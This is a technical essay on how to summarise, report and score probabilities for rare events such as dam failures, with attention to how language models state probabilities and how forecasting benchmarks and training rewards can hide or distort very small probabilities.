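The case for the geometric mean of odds is strongest when the numbers come from different people. Suppose four forecasters say 1 in a million and a fifth, who may have misread the question, says 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 500, almost all of it from the fifth forecaster, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 160,000. The geometric mean protects against answers that are far too high, but not against answers that are far too low. If the fifth forecaster said 1 in a trillion, it would fall to about 1 in 16 million, and if they said zero, it would be zero.

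It also handles new evidence well. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to about 9% and 91%. The table compares pooling before the update with pooling after it.

| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
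|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 50% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 77% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean gives two answers to one question only because the weights stayed equal after the evidence, which produced the 50% in the last column. If a single forecaster starts with equal credence in two hypotheses, one putting the chance at 1% and the other at 50%, the right answer after the evidence is 77%. The evidence was more probable under the 50% hypothesis, so the forecaster should raise their credence in it to about 83%, as well as updating the chance under each hypothesis.

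How to combine two probabilities depends on what they represent. One forecaster's rival hypotheses exclude one another, so their probabilities can be combined using the law of total probability. Estimates from several forecasters are imperfect readings of much the same evidence, and each forecaster has presumably already averaged over hypotheses. No theorem requires a particular rule for pooling these estimates. Repeated answers from one language model look more like noisy estimates than rival hypotheses, since much of their variation comes from random sampling.

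The choice of summary can change an estimate a lot. A 2022 essay, entered in a contest run by the philanthropic organization Future Fund, put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, while conventional averages of the survey it used fell roughly between 10% and 50%. In the essay's model, catastrophe requires six steps, and 42 survey respondents gave a probability for each. The essay simulated many combinations of their answers, multiplied the six probabilities in each, and summarised the results by their geometric mean of odds. One low answer is enough to make a product low, so most combinations gave a fairly low risk.

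A smaller example shows that the drop comes from the choice of summary. If a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half the respondents say 50% and half say 1%, then combining the answers at random gives four equally likely products: 25%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.01%. Their arithmetic mean is 6.5%, but their geometric mean of odds corresponds to about 0.5%. The spread of answers doesn't lower the arithmetic mean, because for independent steps the mean of the product equals the product of the means (25.5% times 25.5%).

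Critics of the essay therefore proposed pooling the respondents' answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds, then running the model and taking the arithmetic mean of the resulting distribution. In the two-step case, pooling first gives about 9% for each step and 0.8% for the catastrophe. This is close to what the essay's method gives here, because the respondents gave single numbers and pooling left no uncertainty to average over. If pooling instead gave a distribution of probabilities for each step, the high ones would still raise the final mean.

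The right answer for the survey therefore depends on why the respondents disagreed. If they were making noisy estimates from shared evidence, pooling first is reasonable and the low figure may be right. If half of them understood something that the other half had missed, the arithmetic mean should include the possibility that the first half is right. Whichever half was right about one step would then also be right about the other, so the only possible products would be 25% and 0.01%, and the mean would rise to about 12.5%.

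The essay also claimed that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. This is a claim about the median, and it can be true even if the mean is much higher. The essay's practical advice was to spend more on finding out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one. The criticism doesn't undermine this advice, for the same reason that a survey of the dam's foundation can be worth its price.

### A range, or no number at all

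All the summaries so far require the forecaster to weight the hypotheses. Defenders of credal sets deny that thin evidence justifies any particular weights. Suppose an engineer knows only that the dam's chance of failing lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Spreading credence evenly over that interval gives a mean of about 1 in 2,000. Spreading it evenly over the orders of magnitude gives about 1 in 6,900. Both are ways of assuming nothing further, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

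Zanetti makes this argument against seismic logic trees. Expert panels often judge each model only qualitatively, and the analyst then has some freedom in converting those judgements into weights, which can raise or lower the estimated hazard. Someone who struggles to give a precise probability for an earthquake is unlikely to find it easier to give one for a model. Zanetti's alternative, adapted from the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley, is a series of nested sets of probabilities. An engineer might hold with low confidence that the dam's chance of failing is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and with high confidence only that it is below 1 in 1,000. Higher-stakes decisions demand more confidence, so the decision-maker should use a wider set.

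A wide set of probabilities often fails to settle the decision. If the chance of the $1 billion loss is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between $1,000 and $1 million. Lowering the reservoir costs $20,000, so the range alone doesn't show whether to do it. A worst-case rule would justify lowering the water, but it would also justify spending $900,000 to avert the loss, even if nearly all the evidence pointed to a sound dam. And an operator who lowers the water for $20,000 is acting as though the chance were at least 1 in 50,000. A defender of credal sets can fairly answer that acting as though something were so is different from believing it, but the operator still needs a way to choose. Ranges without weights are also hard to score.

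*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies a related approach to AI. Its main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which evidence theory calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. A probability estimate might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it closes once someone has seen every side.

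Lohn suggests that experts on AI catastrophe give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the second case the expert has almost no evidence and has divided the ignorance in the same one-to-three ratio as the little evidence there is. A policymaker would want to know which of these the expert meant. For rare events the first number will be close to zero whatever the hazard, so the useful information is in the other two. Ignorance is almost zero for a lottery ticket but may be large for a new technology.

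But someone who has to bet on the die still needs a price, and neither 1/6 nor 4/6 provides one. Assuming that each unseen side has a one in three chance of carrying a star gives a usable estimate of 1/3. Lohn argues that probability is poorly suited to existential risk from AI, but only asks policymakers to consider, in addition to the usual question, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A language model could answer both of these questions and still state a probability.

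### A precise number with a statement of its resilience

Gregory Lewis proposes that forecasters give a precise number and also state its resilience, meaning how far they would expect it to move with more evidence or thought. On this view, a vague range mixes how likely the event is with how well founded the estimate is, and stating them separately preserves both pieces of information.

For the dam, a model could write, "The probability is about 1 in 10,000. A survey of the foundation would probably cut this to about 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that it would raise it to 1 in 1,000." The operator can act on the first estimate and use the rest to decide whether to pay for the survey. Someone who knew from long records that the chance was 1 in 10,000 would give the same number and add that a survey would hardly change it. Pearl's account of confidence in a probability supports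 this practice.

Evidence can change the resilience of a probability estimate without changing the estimate itself. In Zanetti's example, new data on small, frequent earthquakes may make experts more confident in a model without altering their best estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports likelihood and confidence separately, using a numerical scale for likelihood, where "very likely" means 90–100%, and a qualitative scale for confidence.

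Defenders of credal sets will object that forecasting how far a probability might move requires weights on the hypotheses, which thin evidence can't supply. They are right about exact figures. But "a survey could raise this tenfold" is useful even when the chance of that is rough, and it shows the reader what evidence to look for, unlike a bare range. If even a rough weight would be invented, the model can say so, give the probability under each hypothesis, and leave the weights to the reader.

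| Summary | Question it answers | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | How likely is the dam to fail this year? | 1 in 9,900 |
| Median | What chance is the true one as likely to exceed as to fall below? | 1 in a million |
| Mode | Which single value of the chance is most credible? | 1 in a million |
| 95th percentile | What chance is the true one unlikely to exceed? | 1 in 1,000 |
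| Geometric mean of odds | What compromise would several forecasters reach if their estimates were noisy readings of shared evidence? | 1 in 500,000, if nine forecasters in ten said 1 in a million and one said 1 in 1,000 |
| Credal set | Which chances does the evidence leave open, if it supports no weights? | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean with resilience | How likely is the failure, and what would change the estimate? | 1 in 9,900, moving to 1 in 1,000 if a survey finds the flaw and to 1 in a million if it rules the flaw out |

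## What do models report now, and how far does the wording of the question move it?

Neither the user's question nor the model's answer usually specifies which of these summaries is meant. But when a model gives an interval as well as a number, a reader can check where in the interval the number falls. Kauk collected both from many models. The survey shows what many current models answer when asked the same question, but that question is about a contested risk of several percent, so the results can't show how models handle a chance of 1 in a million.

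### Agreement on 10%

Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and put it to the 241 models, from 33 developers, on 6 November 2026. The models' mean answer was 10.2% and their median was 10%. Without the lowest and highest 5% of models, the answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The AI researchers had disagreed far more. There were 1,321 of them, and the same trimming leaves a range from 0% to 70%. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

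The models' estimates are also converging. Their standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released since. Their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because models learn from much of the same text. In 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk from AI over the next century at 10% in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, so the number has been in print for years. If a model is only repeating a published figure, the figure doesn't summarise a credal distribution of the model's own, and there may be no answer to whether it is a mean or a median.

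The estimates do vary with the model. Kauk used price as a rough proxy for capability and found that a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. The upper bounds rose even faster, while the lower bounds hardly rose.

### Mean or median?

Many current models let users choose how much they reason before answering. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning raised the average upper bound by 2.7 percentage points but barely changed the estimate. If a forecaster's belief spreads upward and nothing else changes, the mean must rise, but the median can stay the same. This suggests that models report something closer to a median.

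The expected effect is too small to support that conclusion. The paper does not report the average bounds, but its odds ratios and percentage-point changes imply bounds of very roughly 2% and 29%. The table treats these as the 5th and 95th percentiles of two standard distributions, the lognormal and the beta, then raises the upper bound by 2.7 points. The beta has a thinner upper tail than the lognormal and cannot exceed 1.

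| Distribution | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10.6% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Beta | 12.5% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

A mean would rise by less than one point, and a median by up to 0.7 points. The estimate's odds actually rose by 7%. For an estimate of 10%, that is a rise of about 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to +1.3 points. Every change in the table falls within that interval. The lower bounds also tended to fall as reasoning increased, which would shrink the expected rise in the mean further.

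The level of the estimate doesn't show whether it is a mean or a median either. An average of about 10% is close to the mean if the beliefs are lognormal, and close to the median if they follow a beta distribution. Two percentiles don't determine the shape of a distribution, and its mean depends on that shape. These figures are also averages over many models, so the interval may not match that of any single model. Kauk has published the raw answers, so others could fit each model separately, but they would still have to assume a shape.

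The order of the answers may matter too. The required format put the estimate before the two bounds, so a model could write a familiar 10% and then build an interval around it. Extra reasoning might widen the interval without changing the estimate.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, made a more direct comparison using everyday questions. Models read a one-sentence description of a scene and were asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. Separate prompts added a fact that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. In one version of the experiment, the model gave a single probability. In the other, it gave five and assigned each a weight for how likely that estimate was to be right. These weighted estimates form a small credal distribution, from which one can calculate a weighted mean or take the mode, the estimate with the most weight.

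In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the new fact moved the single answer by an average of 18.6 points in the expected direction. It moved the most heavily weighted of the five estimates (the mode) by 14.0 points and their weighted mean by 10.7, so the single answer behaved more like the mode than the mean. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, the single answer moved by an amount between the two, slightly closer to the mode's. OLMo-2-7B's single answer matched neither, moving by 20.0 points while the mode and mean each moved by about 6. The choice between mode and mean hardly mattered for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Jhang ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, because its five estimates were much closer together than the small models' were.

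Jhang thought of this comparison only after seeing the results. It concerns how far answers move, and it uses questions where most probabilities are far from zero. Still, it gives reason to suspect that some models, when asked for one number, report the value they rate most credible. For the dam in the running example, such a model would report 1 in a million, about a hundredth of the mean.

### Percentages and odds in a public survey

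Among people, changing the format of a question can have a much larger effect than changing the summary. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) answered questions about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

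In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

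The follow-up changed two things at once. Respondents answered in odds instead of percentages, and they had just read a list that included some very small probabilities. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement proposed separating the effects by showing one group the tiny examples as percentages and another group odds with only ordinary examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Either effect could be large. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds given for the newborn, so people may have looked for the rarest thing on the list and put extinction near it. But the percentage format can also affect answers, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% as the smallest whole number above zero.

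Other surveys can't settle which answer is better. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey of 395 people in the United States with a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, the same figure as the tournament's first survey. The respondents were fairly confident in their answers. The matching medians show that 5% is repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still depend heavily on the format.

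Nobody gave the follow-up to the experts or the superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect them less, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimate dropped by only three orders of magnitude, it would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

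*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris and the institute, 2023) describes two opposite errors. People usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but they give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. One proposed remedy is to ask whether an event is more or less likely than a reference risk, such as being struck by lightning. Such comparisons could show whether a forecaster ranks small probabilities consistently. They might not make the estimates accurate, because a lightning risk was among the examples people saw before their estimates fell sharply.

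No one appears to have run the two-format experiment on language models. Kauk's prompt used a single English wording and asked for a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as the model needed. If asked for odds, the same models might answer "1 in 10" or something far smaller. A format effect is plausible because models learn from text in which people discuss car accidents in percentages and lotteries in odds. But models also convert between the two formats far more reliably than most survey respondents, which might remove the effect. An experimenter could test this by giving each model the same question in both formats, with and without the list of examples, in separate conversations.

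### Rewording the question for a model

Researchers have measured how smaller changes in wording affect models, mostly with ordinary probabilities. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on decisions in which the same probabilities were described as chances of either a gain or a loss. The models' recommendations shifted with the description, by amounts that varied widely between models, and the average shift was smaller when the good outcome was more probable. Stating both the chance of gain and the chance of loss in the prompt reduced the shift substantially, while telling the model to work out the complementary probabilities itself reduced it less. Because the prompt supplied the probabilities, the experiment doesn't show whether wording would similarly shift the probabilities that models produce themselves.

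In one test, Jhang measured how far models moved their stated probabilities when given a new fact, presented either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average movement by 2.0 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.8 in OLMo-2-7B and 5.4 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Some reduction is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence than an established fact. But the answers also moved in the wrong direction more often, which lower trust in the fact would not justify. In GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 11.7% of cases, up from 9.2% with the first wording.

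Asking for five weighted estimates had a larger effect, and it matters more for rare events. When models gave a single number, many of their answers were extreme, meaning 5% or less or 95% or more. When Jhang instead took the weighted mean of five estimates, the extreme answers became much less common:

| Model | Extreme answers, single number | Extreme answers, mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% |
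| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% |

The share fell in all 15 of the model configurations that Jhang formally tested. For everyday questions this may be an improvement, since answering 100% too readily leaves no room to adjust for further evidence. For a rare event, an answer below 5% is usually correct, and a method that pulls answers away from zero can introduce a large error. If a model puts 90% of its weight on 1 in a million and 10% on 5%, the weighted mean is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the 5%. The mean should include that estimate if it represents a real hypothesis about a hidden flaw, but if the model wrote it only because the prompt asked for five numbers, the result is thousands of times too high.

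Jhang's data can't distinguish these cases because the annotators recorded only whether a fact should raise or lower the probability, so there is no correct number to compare with the answers. Anyone using this method for rare events would first need to test it on events whose probabilities are known, such as the failure of a component with a long service record.

### Words such as "unlikely"

Models often answer in words instead of numbers, and the reader then has to interpret the words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to translate 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole numbers between 0 and 100. They compared the results with a summary of 20 studies in which people did a similar task.

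The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people do. The average for "possible" was about 51 in models and 37 in people. "Likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 in models but only 85 in people. The excess may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence is weak. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the excess.

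As a result, someone who reads that a dam failure is "unlikely" will tend to imagine a lower probability than the model would give for that word, and so be more reassured than they should be. Context can add to the problem. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it described a statement they believed than when it described one they didn't.

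In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked it for a matching word, and then asked it separately to turn the word back into a number. The best model, GPT-5.5, missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 25 points, worse than if they had answered 50 every time.

An error of 4.5 points is tolerable for a forecast of 60% but too large for rare events, since 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million differ by less than a tenth of a point. The study's word list also had nothing between "impossible" and "very unlikely", and answers had to be whole numbers, so the study can't show what a model means by "extremely unlikely" or "vanishingly small". Until someone measures that, a reader who needs the order of magnitude is better off asking for a number.

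### Rounding, and a possible floor near 1%

Numerical answers can also hide small probabilities when models round them. Jhang cites an earlier study in which models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of 5. Forecasting researchers have noticed the same tendency, and *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts telling models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers".

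Rounding can hide the effect of evidence. In Jhang's experiment, OLMo-2-7B gave the same probability before and after seeing the new fact for 29% of the facts. When it gave five estimates instead, the weighted mean stayed the same for only about 1% of them. For Qwen3-8B, the share of unchanged answers fell from about 20% to about 5%. Many of the facts evidently affected what the models wrote, but not by enough to change a single rounded number. With five estimates, however, more of both models' answers also moved in the wrong direction.

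In the running example, rounding to a whole percentage would turn both the mean of 1 in 9,900 and the median of 1 in a million into 0%. If the model instead treats 1% as the smallest answer it can give, both become 1%. In either case, the user sees the same number whether the model reports the mean or the median.

An answer of either 0% or 1% would mislead the dam operator. With $1 billion at stake, a probability of 0% justifies spending nothing to prevent a failure, and 1% justifies spending up to $10 million. The correct limit for the running example is $100,900. If a survey found the hidden flaw, the chance of failure would rise to 1 in 1,000, but the rounded answer would stay at 0% or 1%.

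We don't know whether current models have such a floor. Kauk's format allowed very small numbers, but most models answer the question with about 10%, so it does not test whether they would use them. Petridis and colleagues allowed only whole numbers. Jhang allowed decimals, but the analysis of extreme answers groups all answers from 0% to 5% together.

A first test could use invented lotteries with odds ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. The prompt would describe the rules and ask for the chance of winning as a percentage, as a decimal and as "1 in X". A model could not recall the answers from its training data because the lotteries are new, and its answers would be easy to check because the rules determine the odds. If the percentages clustered at 0% or 1% while the "1 in X" answers were correct, the format would be at fault. A second test could use a lottery that might be rigged and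 state the probability that it is, so that the mean, median and mode of the chance of winning were all known and far apart. The model's answer would then show which of the three it reports when the question doesn't specify one.

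## How can a single number for a rare event be scored?

A tester can check a forecast about a dam, unlike one about an invented lottery, only against whether the event happened. Either outcome is possible under almost any stated probability, so the tester has to judge many forecasts together.

Suppose dams of a certain type fail at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model says 1 in 1,000 for each of them. Compared with a forecaster who states the true rate, the model should expect an extra Brier penalty of (0.001 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0000008, per question. Its expected extra logarithmic penalty is

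$$0.0001 \ln\frac{0.0001}{0.001} + 0.9999 \ln\frac{0.9999}{0.999} \approx 0.00067$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

The error is hard to detect because failures are so scarce. The tiny size of these penalties would not be enough to make it so, because when two forecasters each give one fixed number for every dam, the number of failures determines which scores better. Among 3,000 independent dams, the true rate implies an average of 0.3 failures a year, and the model's rate implies 3.

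| Failures among 3,000 dams | Probability at the true rate | Rate the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1 in 10,000, by a factor of about 15 |
| One | 22% | 1 in 10,000, by a factor of about 1.5 |
| Two | 3% | 1 in 1,000, by a factor of about 7 |

If no dam fails, a tester who began with no preference between the two rates should be about 94% confident in the lower one. But about a quarter of the time, the record will be nearly useless or will favour the wrong rate. Rarer events need proportionally more questions. Favouring 1 in a million over 1 in 100,000 by the same factor of 15 would take 300,000 questions with no events.

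Small tests also tend to give better scores to numbers that are too low. Suppose each dam has an independent 10% chance of the hidden flaw in the running example, so that the mean, 1 in 9,900, is the right forecast for every dam. In a test on 3,000 dams, there is a 74% chance that none fails. If none does, a model that reports the median of 1 in a million scores better under both rules than one that reports the mean. Proper scoring rules favour the mean only in expectation, which depends on failures that a test of this size usually won't include.

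### Questions that share a cause

The factor of 15 depends on the 3,000 outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that all the dams stand in one river basin and fail only in an extreme flood, which destroys 1 in 100 of them. If such a flood comes once a century on average, each dam's yearly chance of failing is 1 in 10,000. If it comes once a decade, the chance is 1 in 1,000. A year with no failures has a probability of about 99% in the first case and 90% in the second, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.1. Reaching a factor of 15 would take about 28 years without a flood.

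Benchmarks for language models contain similar clusters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 72,136 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, but these came from only 1,367 events, about 53 per event. For example, "Who will win the NBA championship?" produces a question for each team, and only one team can win, so a tester can't count those questions as independent evidence.

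When outcomes share a cause, gambling can also improve a forecaster's score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hidden coin toss that determines whether all later tosses land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster says 50% for each toss and gets an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69. A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance gets 0.64 if the hidden toss favored heads and 0.87 if it favored tails. Over a long series, a gambler who guessed right will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

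When many events share a rare cause, a model that bets against the cause will nearly always score well. In a river basin with one flood a century, a model that gives every dam a probability of failing close to zero will beat an honest model in about 99 years out of 100. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking. That works for elections, but a tester would need centuries of records, or many unconnected basins, to see enough extreme floods.

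### How common metrics hide the error

Benchmarks usually mix rare events with common ones and report an average. Under the Brier score, the model's error over all 3,000 dams adds about 0.0024 to its expected total penalty. Changing a single forecast on another question from 50% to 49% moves the total by about 0.01, up or down depending on the outcome. The logarithmic score handles the mixture much better, because that error adds about 2 nats to the expected total and the same change in forecast moves it by only about 0.02.

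Even for events with a 5% chance, an average Brier score can give little credit for predicting them well. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips gets an average score of about 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the average penalty on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster gets about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

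Expected calibration error, another standard metric, also makes the error hard to see, but for a different reason. The tester sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The metric is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With ten bins, every forecast below 10% goes into the same one. In a test made up only of dams, a tenfold overestimate would produce an expected gap of just 0.0009. The five models that Yang and colleagues highlight had calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.067, so a model that overestimated every dam's risk tenfold would appear far better calibrated than any of them.

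Errors within a bin can also cancel. If the model makes 900 forecasts of 1 in 1,000 for these dams, it predicts about 0.8 failures too many. If it also makes 100 forecasts of 5% for events that happen 5.8% of the time, it predicts 0.8 events too few, and the expected gap is about zero. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model they tested, is almost always right in the lowest and highest bins, but that result can't show whether o3 distinguishes 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

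A tester could instead use one bin per order of magnitude, but would then need many more forecasts. Estimating a frequency to within about 50% takes roughly 16 events, so a bin near 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 16,000 independent forecasts.

Even with ideal bins, good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one favourite in five wins instead of one in ten. The logarithmic score correctly ranks the better-informed forecaster higher, with a total penalty of 3.2 against 5.6.

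Mistakes in the answer key cause a further problem. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides how questions turned out. If 1% of answers are wrong in both directions, a dam with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a recorded failure rate of about 1%:

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.0101$$

The forecast with the best expected score is then about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Real errors may be less symmetrical, since a search tool might rarely report a dam failure that didn't happen. But a record can't test a forecast of 1 in 10,000 unless false reports of failure are much rarer than that. Training on noisy answers could also teach a model to avoid very small probabilities. That could be one reason for a floor near 1%, if current models have one.

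### Training on five proper scores

Developers can also use a scoring rule as a reward during training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. They trained a separate copy under each of five strictly proper rules, keeping the data and settings the same, and tested all the copies on 965 other questions.

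| Training reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The five rules penalise errors differently across the probability scale, and the trained models differed too. The log-trained model had the lowest calibration error, and the Brier-trained model had the lowest Brier score by a tiny margin. When Turtel and colleagues repeated those two conditions with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly lower average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Their average calibration error was still lower, 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log-trained run was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained one.

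The study did not test very rare events. In its test set, 28.5% of the events happened. Even if all 965 questions had been about events as rare as the dam failures, and none of the events had happened, that result would have favoured a probability of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 2.4.

Turtel and colleagues also clipped every probability to the range 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the logarithmic penalty at about 6.9. Answers of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million therefore get the same reward. The mean and the median of the running example both become 1 in 1,000, so the training can't favour one over the other.

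The training method makes this worse. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight are below the floor of 1 in 1,000, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer who wants a model to distinguish small probabilities would have to lower the floor and include many more questions about rare events.

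### Grading only the disasters

Grading only the forecasts made before disasters makes always predicting disaster a good strategy, and a skilled forecaster then has to choose between honesty and looking good. A tester may be tempted to grade this way because failures carry so much of the information. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites a trial in Italy as an example of judging forecasters only after an extreme event. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public, though the scientists won their appeal.

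They demonstrated the effect with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerator. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator scored better, with an error of 1.61 against the good forecaster's 2.12.

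Real data gave an equally strange result. When Lerch and colleagues graded forecasts of US inflation only on quarters when inflation was high, all four of their statistical models seemed to predict it better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

Giving disasters extra weight causes the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a tester multiplies a proper score by *w* whenever the event happens. A forecaster whose true probability is *q* then gets the best expected score by reporting

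$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

If a score counts each disaster a thousand times and every other outcome once, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%. If the score counts only disasters, the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes.

Choosing questions by their outcomes has the same effect as weighting them. If a dataset included every dam that failed but only one in a thousand of those that stood, 9% would again be the best answer. Question sets built from news stories have this bias, because reporters cover school closures but seldom write about schools that stay open. One such set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. The answer was yes, though Paleka and colleagues note that any reasonable forecaster would have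 thought such a specific event very unlikely.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. A tester would collect all the dams for which the model said 1 in 1,000, including those that stood, and count how many failed. Each failure still gives a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 a logarithmic score 2.3 nats better than that of one who said 1 in 10,000. But about 2,600 dams that stand cancel that advantage, and a tester who looks only at disasters never counts them.

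### What weighted scores can repair

A tester can emphasise rare events without rewarding exaggeration by weighting the decisions that a forecast affects. Each decision has a threshold, the probability at which the user would change what they do. A dam operator who can prevent a $1 billion loss by spending $200,000 to lower the water should do so if the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 5,000. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 but the model reports 1 in 1,000, acting on the report would waste $100,000 on average. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 50,000 would lower the water under either number, so the error would cost that operator nothing.

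*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gives the general formula, taken from earlier statistical work. When the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected extra penalty under any smooth proper score is

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,\omega(t)\,dt$$

where ω(*t*) is the weight the rule gives to threshold *t*. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 make up less than a thousandth of the scale. For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which rises steeply near zero. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose a clipped Brier score that covers only a chosen range of thresholds. For dams, that range might run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

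Anyone choosing a scoring rule needs to check how much weight it gives to the probabilities of interest. The weight in Turtel and colleagues' Beta(2,8) rule peaks at 12.5% and falls towards zero below that, although they describe the rule as placing more weight on low probabilities. If both rules have the same total weight, theirs penalises the model's tenfold error about a twentieth as much as the Brier score does.

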